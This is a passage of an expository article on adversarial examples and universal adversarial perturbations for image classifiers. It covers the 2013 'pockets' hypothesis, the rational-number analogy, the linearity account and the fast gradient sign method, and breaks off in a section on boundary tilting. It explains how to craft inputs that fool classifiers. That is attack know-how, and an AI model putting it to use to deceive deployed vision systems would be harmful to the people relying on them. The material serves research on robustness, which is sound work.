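# Universal adversarial perturbations and the low-probability "pockets" of a neural network's input space

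## Input space, decision boundaries and small perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern that changes an image classifier's label for most images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image-recognition networks of the time. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that a small change designed for a single image can alter its label, and placed the resulting inputs in low-probability "pockets". Researchers have disagreed ever since about what these pockets are, how large they are, and whether training shaped them or never reached them, and most of the disagreement is about geometry.

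An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Treat the list as coordinates and the image becomes a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. This is the input space. The classifier $f$ sends every point $x$ in it to one of $k$ labels:

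$$f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1, \dots, k\}, \qquad d = 150{,}528.$$

The network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. A label's decision region is the set of points that receive that label, and the decision boundary is where the two highest scores tie. The introductory essay *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* explains that one label's region probably consists of many disconnected pieces. It adds that the boundary of a smooth network looks flat under enough magnification, but can look very wrinkled at the scale of changes that matter to people.

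With 256 levels per number, the count of possible images in the input space has more than 362,000 digits (arithmetic), and nearly all of them look like television static. The classifier labels every one. Unless its designers add a "none of these" option, it assigns even static to a class such as a dog breed or a kitchen utensil.

### Where the data lie

The data distribution describes how likely each input is to occur when a classifier is used as intended. For a photo classifier, the likely inputs are the kinds of photographs people take. Training and test images are both sampled from this distribution, so test accuracy measures the classifier's behaviour on likely inputs but not on very unlikely ones.

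*The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* distinguishes three nested sets: images that occur in real life, images a person could recognise, and all points of the input space. A photograph of a coffeepot belongs to all three. If its pixels are changed slightly so that the network classifies it as a macaw, the image is still recognisable but, according to the essay, no longer one that occurs in real life. This assumes, as a simplification, that the network is almost perfectly accurate on real images. Actual networks misclassify some ordinary photographs, so an error alone does not prove that an image is outside the data distribution.

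Many papers in this field also make a stronger claim, the manifold assumption, which says that natural inputs lie on or near a surface (a "manifold") with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Intuitively, a picture of a face varies with pose, lighting, expression and other factors, but these are few compared with the 150,528 input dimensions. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same example, with valid face images on the surface and mostly meaningless noise off it.

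The idea that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) call it a "common belief" in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, and make a simple check by finding the straight-line directions along which two standard datasets vary most. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the figures are 86 and 153. Most of the variance therefore lies in relatively few directions, but the last few percent is spread over all the others, so it is more accurate to say that the data lie near a surface than on one.

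The surface's dimension is less certain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight estimation methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only three parameters vary, two for the camera's position and one for the light. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. On MNIST images of the digit 1, where the accepted range is 8 to 11, they ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. One method produced both of the highest estimates. The other seven gave between 3.5 and 10 for the face and between 7.9 and 15.4 for the digit, which is still a spread of a factor of two or three. A spread that large matters when comparing the measured dimension of a region with that of the data.

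It is also not settled whether there is only one surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites 2023 results by Brown and colleagues in which image classes appear to occupy disconnected surfaces of different dimension. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-light images, also reports low dimension but no evidence of separate surfaces. The two findings concern different data, so they need not conflict.

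### How small is "small"

A perturbation is a list of changes $v$, one for each number in the image, and its norm is its size. Two norms dominate this literature:

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_d^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.

A perturbation can have a large L2 norm even when each number in the image changes only slightly, because there are so many numbers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000. If all 150,528 numbers change by the same amount, each changes by $2000/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 2000/388 \approx 5$ intensity levels out of 255, which few people would notice. But an L2 norm of 2,000 also permits changing 61 numbers from 0 to 255 and leaving the others alone, which would turn about twenty black pixels white. An L-infinity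 limit rules that out by capping the change to each number. The same paper sets this limit at 10 levels, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe as a popular choice in later work.

The average image in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' test data had an L2 norm of about 50,000 and an L-infinity norm of about 250, so each limit is roughly 4% of the corresponding image norm. The two limits still allow different perturbations. A pattern that changes every number by the full 10 levels has an L2 norm of about 3,900, nearly double the L2 limit. Both norms also only approximate what a person would see. For example, brightening the whole picture by 5 levels has about the same L2 norm as a pattern that severely disrupts the classifier's output.

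### Adversarial, universal, transferable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, such as the coffeepot labelled a "macaw". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the aim as changing the classification to a class the attacker chooses, often with minimal perturbation, while a person still recognises the original class. Many experiments, however, count any wrong label as a success.

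The perturbation in an ordinary adversarial example belongs to its image. Add the coffeepot's perturbation to a photograph of a pillow and there is no particular reason to expect anything to happen. A universal perturbation works on most images without adjustment, as if one transparent sticker, laid over nearly any photograph, changed the answer. The logical difference is the order of two phrases. For ordinary adversarial examples, *for every image there exists* a small perturbation that works. For universal ones, *there exists* a small perturbation that works *for nearly every image*, which is a much stronger claim. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write it as two conditions on a single vector $v$:

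$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the data distribution, $\xi$ the limit on the perturbation's size, $p$ the norm used to measure it, and $1-\delta$ the minimum share of images on which the perturbation must work. The algorithm builds $v$ from many single-image perturbations.

The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, which researchers estimate on a set of test images. It is the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of which label is correct. Suppose a network labels 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and adding the perturbation changes its answer on 800 of the 1,000. The fooling rate is 80%, even though some of those 800 answers were already wrong and a few may have become right. One paper's fooling rate therefore should not be compared with another's loss of accuracy.

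A perturbation transfers when it fools a network other than the one it was computed for. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, warn against confusing transfer with universality, because "universal" refers to images, and a universal perturbation may or may not carry over to other networks. Transfer varies in degree and can be stronger in one direction than the other. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests, a perturbation computed for VGG-19 had a fooling rate of 77.8% on that network and 53.6% on GoogLeNet, while one computed for GoogLeNet had a rate of only 39.8% on VGG-19. Both are convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional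 networks show limitations against vision transformers, a newer design, so the older transfer figures should not be generalized to all image models.

### Three meanings of "low probability"

The phrase "low-probability region" causes a good deal of trouble, because it can mean at least three things.

- *Rare in the data*: the data distribution almost never produces an input there.
- *Small in volume*: the region takes up a tiny share of the input space.
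- *Rare under noise*: random noise added to a given input almost never lands there.

Szegedy and colleagues used two of these senses of "low probability". They introduced the word "pockets" for regions that random noise around an input rarely reaches, but when they asked why test sets do not reveal the problem, they meant that such inputs rarely occur in the data.

A region can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the input space is a large sheet of paper, the data distribution is a thin pencil line across it, and one photograph is a dot on the line. The blank paper far from the line covers nearly the whole sheet but contains no data, so it is rare in the data despite its enormous volume. The line has almost no area but contains all of the data. A disc the size of a pinhead around the dot has negligible area and contains hardly any of the line, but a small random nudge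 to the dot always lands inside the disc.

In many dimensions, random noise can miss a region that is both huge and nearby, which the sheet of paper cannot show. Suppose the boundary near some photograph is perfectly flat and lies at an L2 distance of 50, so that everything beyond it, which is half of an unbounded input space, has a different label. Adding random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000, forty times that distance, almost never moves the photograph across the boundary. A random vector in $d$ dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to any one chosen direction, and its typical component along that direction is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. With $d = 150{,}528$, that fraction is 1/388, so the noise typically moves the photograph about 5 units towards the boundary or away from it, a tenth of the distance needed to cross.

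The numbers in this example are close to real ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise must have a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most of their images. By the same formula, the nearest boundary would be about 52 away. Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, and some images are closer to them than others. When the team tested random vectors of norm 2,000 on CaffeNet, about 10% of the images changed label.

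Failing to find adversarial examples by random sampling is weak evidence that they occupy little volume, because random noise can miss a region that fills half of the input space. A test set without adversarial examples also shows only that they are rare in the data, not that they occupy little volume.

### Unlearned regions

An unlearned region is a part of the input space that the training data did not constrain. The network still assigns labels there, but it is extrapolating, and training on the same data from different random starting values could have produced different labels. This definition does not follow from the earlier ones, though people sometimes use the term as if it did.

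If the top-left pixel is black in every training image, its value is always 0. The network multiplies that value by a weight, and each correction to the weight during training is proportional to the pixel's value, so the weight keeps its random initial value. If a later image has a bright top-left pixel, the output shifts by an amount unrelated to any training example.

Melamed and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two layers, of which training changes only the first. They assume that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ directions of the input space left over at right angles to it. Training adjusts each neuron's weights only along directions that the data contain, so the part of the weights that points in the leftover directions keeps its random starting value. The output is nevertheless sensitive there. At any input on the subspace, the steepness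 of the output in the leftover directions is, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons and $k$ is now the number of them active on that input. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.35 (arithmetic). When there are many more leftover directions than neurons, the authors also prove that a perturbation along those directions flips the network's yes-or-no answer, and that it is small provided enough of the relevant neurons are active. The direction it takes is the same for all inputs with the same answer, and only the required length varies. That makes it a universal perturbation, and one that owes its existence entirely to directions in which the network learned nothing.

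The result is exact, but only under strict conditions. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST figures above suggest that real images vary a little in most directions, so training constrains those directions weakly rather than not at all. Smaller starting weights reduce the effect, as does a strong enough penalty on large weights during training.

A network can learn a region of input space that is far from its training data. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a photograph of a familiar object from a new angle can be far from every training image in pixel space, yet keep the same label and statistical structure. Researchers hope that deep networks will generalise to such cases. Where a network does so reliably, training has constrained its outputs even far from the training images.

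The term "unlearned region" is also unrelated to machine unlearning, because such a region never held anything to remove. Machine unlearning removes particular training data, or their influence, from a finished model. For example, a hospital that deletes a patient's records would need it to make its diagnostic model behave as though it had never seen them.

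## The 2013 discovery of adversarial examples and the idea of pockets

Szegedy and colleagues released *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013 and last revised it in February 2014. The abstract reports two findings. The first is about what single units inside a network represent and has no bearing on pockets. The second is that an imperceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, makes an accurate network mislabel it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different data. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start the study of attacks on neural networks and defences against them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also first presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013. They used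 gradients to create inputs that evaded several kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

Szegedy's team tested the common but rarely stated assumption that, for a training image $x$, there should be some small radius $\varepsilon$ such that the network gives $x + r$ the correct label, with high probability, whenever $\|r\| < \varepsilon$. Many older methods, which label a point by its similarity to known examples, rely on this kind of smoothness. It also fits what people know about pictures, since a change too small to see does not turn a school bus into something else. People who argued for deep networks at the time stressed generalisation to inputs far from the training data and took generalisation to nearby inputs for granted.

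Strictly speaking, some such radius nearly always exists. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if the correct label has the highest score at $x$, it also has the highest score at every point close enough to $x$. The abstract describes the learned mappings as "fairly discontinuous", but the issue is whether the radius is at least as large as the smallest change a person would notice.

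### Searching for the nearest mislabelled image

To find out, Szegedy and colleagues picked an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change that would produce that label. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem is

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \qquad x + r \in [0,1]^d.$$

The second condition keeps every pixel in the legal range, so that the result is still an image.

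This problem is hard to solve directly because the label $f$ jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. The team replaced the first condition with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d.$$

The loss measures how badly the network's scores at $x+r$ match the chosen label. Because it has a slope, box-constrained L-BFGS can do the minimisation. This is a standard optimisation routine that estimates curvature from its own recent steps and respects limits on each variable. The constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If $c$ is too high, the routine hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. So the team solved the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$ and searched for the one where the label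 only just changes. (They wrote that they wanted the smallest such $c$, but it should be the largest, because $c$ multiplies the distortion here.) *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same search and notes that bisection is enough to find $c$.

This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so L-BFGS may settle in the wrong one and miss a closer mislabelled image. The reported distances are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum. Later attacks often fix a size limit instead and look for any label change within it, and *NCCR* (2025) still defines a successful attack this way.

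### What the search found

The method worked on every image the team tried, in three families of network: small ones for the MNIST digits, the large photo classifier AlexNet, and a network pre-trained on ten million frames from YouTube. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every image an ostrich after the change. The average distortion in that set was about 0.0065, or less than two intensity levels out of 255. According to the paper, the team chose the examples strictly at random.

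The detailed measurements come from MNIST. The team measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad n = 784,$$

which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{784} = 28$. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to bring accuracy on the training digits from 100% down to 0%. For one with 200 units per layer the figure was 0.065. These changes are about 15 intensity levels, so they are visible as grey speckle on the black background, but the digits remain easy to read.

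Random noise did far less damage, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in these two networks. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the digits. With noise of standard deviation 1, a person can hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

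Three of the other MNIST classifiers were linear: they had no hidden layers and computed each label's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Fooling the one with a light penalty on large weights took an average distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deeper networks. Heavier penalties raised that to 0.1 and then 0.14, but the classifier with the heaviest penalty also mislabelled 20% of ordinary test digits. The paper discusses the linear classifiers only briefly, but they matter a good deal for the idea of pockets.

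### The same images fool other networks

Next the team tested the perturbed digits made for one classifier on the others. The results below, for five of the six classifiers, show the percentage of training digits that each one mislabelled. The names of the two hidden-layer networks give the number of units in each hidden layer. The autoencoder classifier uses features from a network trained to reproduce its own input.

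| Change added to the digits | Average size | Linear, light penalty | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for linear, light penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for linear, heaviest penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Made for 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Made for 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
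| Made for autoencoder classifier | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Perturbations transferred between models, but unevenly. Those made for the 200-200 network fooled the 100-100 network on 20.3% of digits, while random noise nearly five times as large fooled it about a quarter as often. Perturbations made for the 100-100 network fooled the 200-200 network on only 6.6% of digits. The perturbations that transferred best were made for the heavily penalised linear classifier. They were also the largest, so some of their success may come from size alone. Rates on the linear classifier also overstate transfer, because it mislabelled 6.7% of the training digits before they were perturbed.

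All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, so the shared errors might have come from quirks of that training set. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, then perturbed the test digits. Changes made for one first-half network fooled the other on 26.2% of digits, but fooled the second-half network on only 5.9%. Noise of the same size gave the second-half network an error rate of 2.4%, close to its ordinary rate, so the changes caused only three or four percentage points more errors than noise.

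The same two rates rose to 98% and 43% when the team enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, while noise of size 0.1 still produced errors on fewer than 3% of the digits. This is probably because the search stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary. The perturbed digit sits just past that boundary, so a second network whose boundary is slightly further out will still label it correctly. A longer step in the same direction crosses both boundaries. Each network also mislabelled 100% of the enlarged examples made for it, so the errors persisted at least a little way beyond the point where the search had found them.

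The split rules out the explanation that adversarial examples are accidents of one network's random starting weights or of the particular digits in its training set. They may still depend on the data, since both halves came from the same collection of digits.

### Bounds on each layer

The team also tried to locate the instability inside the network. For each layer $k$ they computed an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant $L_k$, the most by which the layer can magnify a change in its input:

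$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k\,\|r\|.$$

A perturbation passes through every layer, so the whole network can magnify it by at most the product $L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K$. For AlexNet, the bound was 2.75 for the first layer, between 7 and 11 for the other four convolutional layers, and between 3 and 4 for the last three layers. Since the first bound is above 1, magnification can begin in the first layer. The product of all eight bounds is about 790,000.

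A small product would have guaranteed that no small perturbation could change the scores much. A large one proves very little, as the team acknowledged, because it describes the worst case at every layer at once, and actual images may not come close to it. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who presented the paper to a reading group in 2014, made the related objection in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that a Lipschitz constant is a global property of the function, while an adversarial example is a local event near one image. The bounds also don't explain why different networks make the same mistakes. Szegedy's team suggested penalising large bounds during training, but did not test the idea in the paper.

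### A first attempt at training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues compared their search to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding examples in the available data that the current model gets wrong, giving them more weight, and training again. Ordinary mining can only select examples that already exist, whereas their search creates new ones close to any training image. Programmers already trained vision networks on shifted or deformed copies of images, but those deformations follow fixed rules that don't depend on where the model is weak.

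They trained the 100-100 MNIST network on ordinary digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, and throughout training they replaced part of the pool with new examples made for the network's current weights. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The difference between 1.3% and 1.2% is ten of the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

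To get this improvement, the team had to generate adversarial examples for the output of each layer, not only for the input pixels, and use them to train the layers above. Those for the higher layers seemed to help most. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later found that the benefit of perturbing hidden layers did not carry over to networks whose units have no upper limit on their output. Those networks made their hidden values so large that the perturbations became small by comparison, and perturbing the input usually worked better. The paper also notes that nobody had shown the 2013 procedure to beat dropout on a leading benchmark, partly because L-BFGS required too much computation for extensive experiments.

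The 1.2% error rate was measured on ordinary digits. It shows that training on adversarial examples can help a small network generalise, but not that the retrained network was harder to fool. Shalizi wondered whether retraining had only moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. Later methods of generating them took less computation, which made that question easier to study.

### "Pockets" and the rational numbers

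The team uses the word "pockets" when explaining why an optimiser succeeds where random noise fails. They write that adversarial examples "represent low-probability (high-dimensional) 'pockets' in the manifold". They appear to use "manifold" for something that the network represents, since they describe traversing it by optimisation in the previous sentence. The paper does not define the term, and it is unclear whether they mean the data manifold.

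In the closing discussion, the team asks how images nearly identical to those in the test set can fool a network that generalises well. Their "possible explanation" is that adversarial examples are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, yet the set of them is dense, "much like the rational numbers", so nearly every test image has one close by.

The rational numbers are the fractions. Between any two numbers on the line, however close together, there is a fraction, so every number has fractions as near to it as anyone likes. That is what "dense" means. But fractions take up no room. They can be written in a list, and one can cover the first with an interval of length $\varepsilon/2$, the second with one of length $\varepsilon/4$, the third with $\varepsilon/8$ and so on. The intervals cover every fraction, and their total length is at most

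$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \frac{\varepsilon}{8} + \dots = \varepsilon,$$

which can be as small as one pleases. A number picked at random from an interval is a fraction with probability zero.

If adversarial examples were like that, the contradiction would disappear. A member of Shalizi's reading group pointed out that test accuracy is an average, so errors with probability zero don't affect it. Shalizi agreed, but suggested that it would be hard to prove that a countable dense set of adversarial dog images exists.

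Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every fraction. For example, it correctly labels $\sqrt{2} = 1.41421\ldots$ as positive, but it labels 1.4142 as negative, because 1.4142 is a fraction, even though it differs from $\sqrt{2}$ by little more than 0.00001. The classifier scores 100% on randomly drawn test numbers, yet every one of those numbers has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it.

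The analogy is coherent, but it requires the classifier's answer to switch infinitely often inside every interval. Tanay and Griffin ask how training would produce such a rule. On their reading, the only explanation the 2013 paper suggested was that deep networks are highly nonlinear. The analogy also doesn't fit very well with the image of a pocket. A "high-dimensional pocket" sounds like a region with some extent in many directions, while a fraction is a single point with correctly labelled numbers arbitrarily close to it on both sides.

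### Whether a network can have such an error set

A real network cannot behave like the toy classifier. Many networks, including AlexNet, consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, so $N$ units allow at most $2^N$ combinations. Within one combination, every score is a linear function of the pixels. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the set of inputs producing each combination can be treated as a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Ties between scores divide these polyhedra along more flat surfaces, so every label's decision region is a finite collection of polyhedra.

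In a small neighbourhood of an image where the correct label is the same throughout, the network's errors cannot both be dense and have zero volume. The errors there also form a finite number of polyhedra. If these have no volume, each is a flat sheet, and finitely many sheets leave gaps between them, as finitely many pencil lines leave white space on a page. If the errors are dense, they leave no gaps, so the polyhedra must fill the whole neighbourhood apart from their edges, and the network is wrong almost everywhere in it.

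The MNIST networks of 2013 used smooth S-shaped units, so they had no linear pieces, but their outputs still varied continuously with the input. If the correct label scores strictly highest for a digit, it also scores highest throughout some small ball around that digit, so errors cannot come arbitrarily close to it. Likewise, any input where a wrong label scores strictly highest is surrounded by a small ball of errors, which has nonzero volume.

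By "much like", Szegedy's team may have meant only that adversarial examples are finely scattered, and a finite network could in principle come close to that. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites a construction in which only $3n+4$ units produce a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth. But a little random noise in the weights destroys most of the teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick trained ordinary ReLU networks on MNIST and counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space, the count stayed close to the number of units. A network with 192 units would therefore have about 192 pieces along a line, and with ten labels its predicted label could change at most about 1,900 times. The toy classifier's label changes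 infinitely often between 1.4142 and 1.4143. These networks were small, and the lines ran from the origin through training digits and not towards adversarial examples, so the count does not exclude fine structure in unusual places, but it does make fine structure everywhere look unlikely. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) likewise objects that it would be odd for networks to learn a boundary resembling the pattern of rational and irrational numbers.

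### What the 2013 measurements say about pockets

The team's own data already fit the analogy badly. Making the step from $\sqrt{2}$ to 1.4142 two-thirds longer leads to another irrational number, which the toy classifier gets right. The same happens from every irrational starting point, so enlarging the perturbations this way would eliminate all the errors they cause. On MNIST, every perturbation still caused an error after being enlarged by about that much.

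Universal perturbations would not exist either. Adding one fixed small number $v$ to a randomly chosen test number gives a fraction with probability zero, so a single shift fools the toy classifier on almost none of them; each number needs its own precisely chosen step. Likewise, if every image had an adversarial neighbour at some exact, isolated spot, there would be no reason to expect one pattern to work for most images.

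A looser version of the pocket idea drops density and claims only that adversarial examples lie in small enclosed regions near each image, which noise seldom hits. The noise results don't establish this, because noise can also miss an enormous region behind a flat boundary, as in the earlier example, and the MNIST figures fit that case. A distortion of 0.06 per pixel is an L2 norm of about 1.7. If a flat boundary lies at that distance, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel typically moves a digit only $\sigma$ towards or away from it. The boundary is therefore seventeen times the typical movement away when $\sigma = 0.1$, and nearly six times when $\sigma = 0.3$, so noise would practically never cross it. Even with $\sigma = 1$, noise would cross a single boundary only about once in twenty tries, and nine such boundaries, one for each wrong digit, would account for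 errors on at most about 40% of the digits. The measured rates were 0%, about 5% and 49%, so noise caused errors no less often than it would with flat boundaries. The excess may be because some digits lie closer to a boundary than average.

The linear classifiers in the same experiments assigned each label a single convex region with flat sides, which leaves no room for scattered pockets. Yet an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to fool the lightly regularised one on every digit. Pockets are therefore not needed to explain why adversarial examples lie close to ordinary inputs or why a classifier resists random noise. Within a year, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the comparison with the rational numbers and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Deep networks might still have small pockets that linear classifiers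 lack. Testing this requires measuring how far the wrong label extends from an adversarial example in chosen directions. In 2013 the team had measured this only along the line of the perturbation itself, up to a distortion of 0.1.

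## Pockets or continuous regions, the dispute of 2014 to 2017

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2014 that starts from the limited precision of digital images. A camera that stores each pixel value in 8 bits discards any detail finer than one intensity level, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every pixel value differs by less than that. They argue that even a linear classifier will treat such images differently if its input has enough dimensions.

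### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier's score for a label is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image, $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score to

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

Suppose no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, add $\varepsilon$ to every number with a positive weight and subtract $\varepsilon$ from every number with a negative weight, so that $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every number now pushes the score in the same direction, and the total increase is

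$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity norm of this perturbation is $\varepsilon$ however many dimensions there are, but its effect grows in proportion to $d$. If the weights stay the same size, the effect is 192 times larger for a photograph of 150,528 numbers than for a digit of 784 pixels.

Random noise doesn't add up like this, because most of its contributions cancel. When the weights are similar in size, the aligned perturbation is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective as noise of the same size, as in the earlier example of a photograph near a flat boundary.

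Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose units that behave almost linearly over much of their range, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the same recipe should work on them, with the slope of the loss in place of the weights:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a straight line and needs no search. With a change of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, a linear MNIST classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the test digits. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, mislabelled 89.4%. The step has an L2 norm of about 7, roughly four times the distance at which Szegedy's team found errors in their MNIST networks. If the network's output curved sharply near each digit, the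 slope at the digit would be a poor guide to the output that far away.

The linear account predicts broad regions because a perturbation only has to raise the wrong label's score, relative to the correct one, by more than the existing gap. Any direction with a positive component along the slope works if the step is long enough, so the successful perturbations fill everything beyond a flat boundary. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ and followed the network's output along the line the method picks out. The errors occupied continuous stretches of the line.

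Adversarial examples transfer between networks if the networks have similar slopes, since a point well beyond one flat boundary is probably also beyond another at a slightly different angle. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the slopes are similar because all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Training is stable enough to find roughly the same linear classifier from different samples of the data.

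They tested this on digits that fooled a maxout network. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to stored reference points, the figure was 54.3%. Similarity to a linear classifier therefore explains much of the agreement, though the team did not claim that it explains every shared mistake.

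They also concluded that if the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from, a perturbation made for one image should work on others. The rational-number analogy implies that it should not.

### The objections of Tanay and Griffin

Tanay and Griffin agreed that pockets were unnecessary but found the linear argument unconvincing. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical values as the dimension $d$ grows, the score, $w \cdot x$, and the change in it, $w \cdot \eta$, both grow in proportion to $d$, so their ratio stays the same.

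They demonstrated this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and adding some noise. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. It was no easier to fool on the large images, although they had about fifty times as many dimensions. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

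The experiment refutes the claim that more dimensions alone make a classifier fragile. The comparison with noise still holds, because the gap between an aligned change and a random one widens as $\sqrt{d}$. Dimension can explain why noise is so harmless, but something else must explain why the boundary is close to the images.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. Moving an image from the black class towards the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further turns that half white. A person would change the label too, so the changed image is not an adversarial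 example.

Their third objection is that the perturbations look different for linear classifiers and deep networks. Those that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep photo classifier, are invisible and look like fine-grained noise when magnified. An explanation that fits the linear case may therefore not hold for deep networks.

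### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's alternative account assumes that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. A decision boundary must cut this surface in the right place to separate the classes, but it also extends into the rest of the input space, where its angle hardly affects accuracy.

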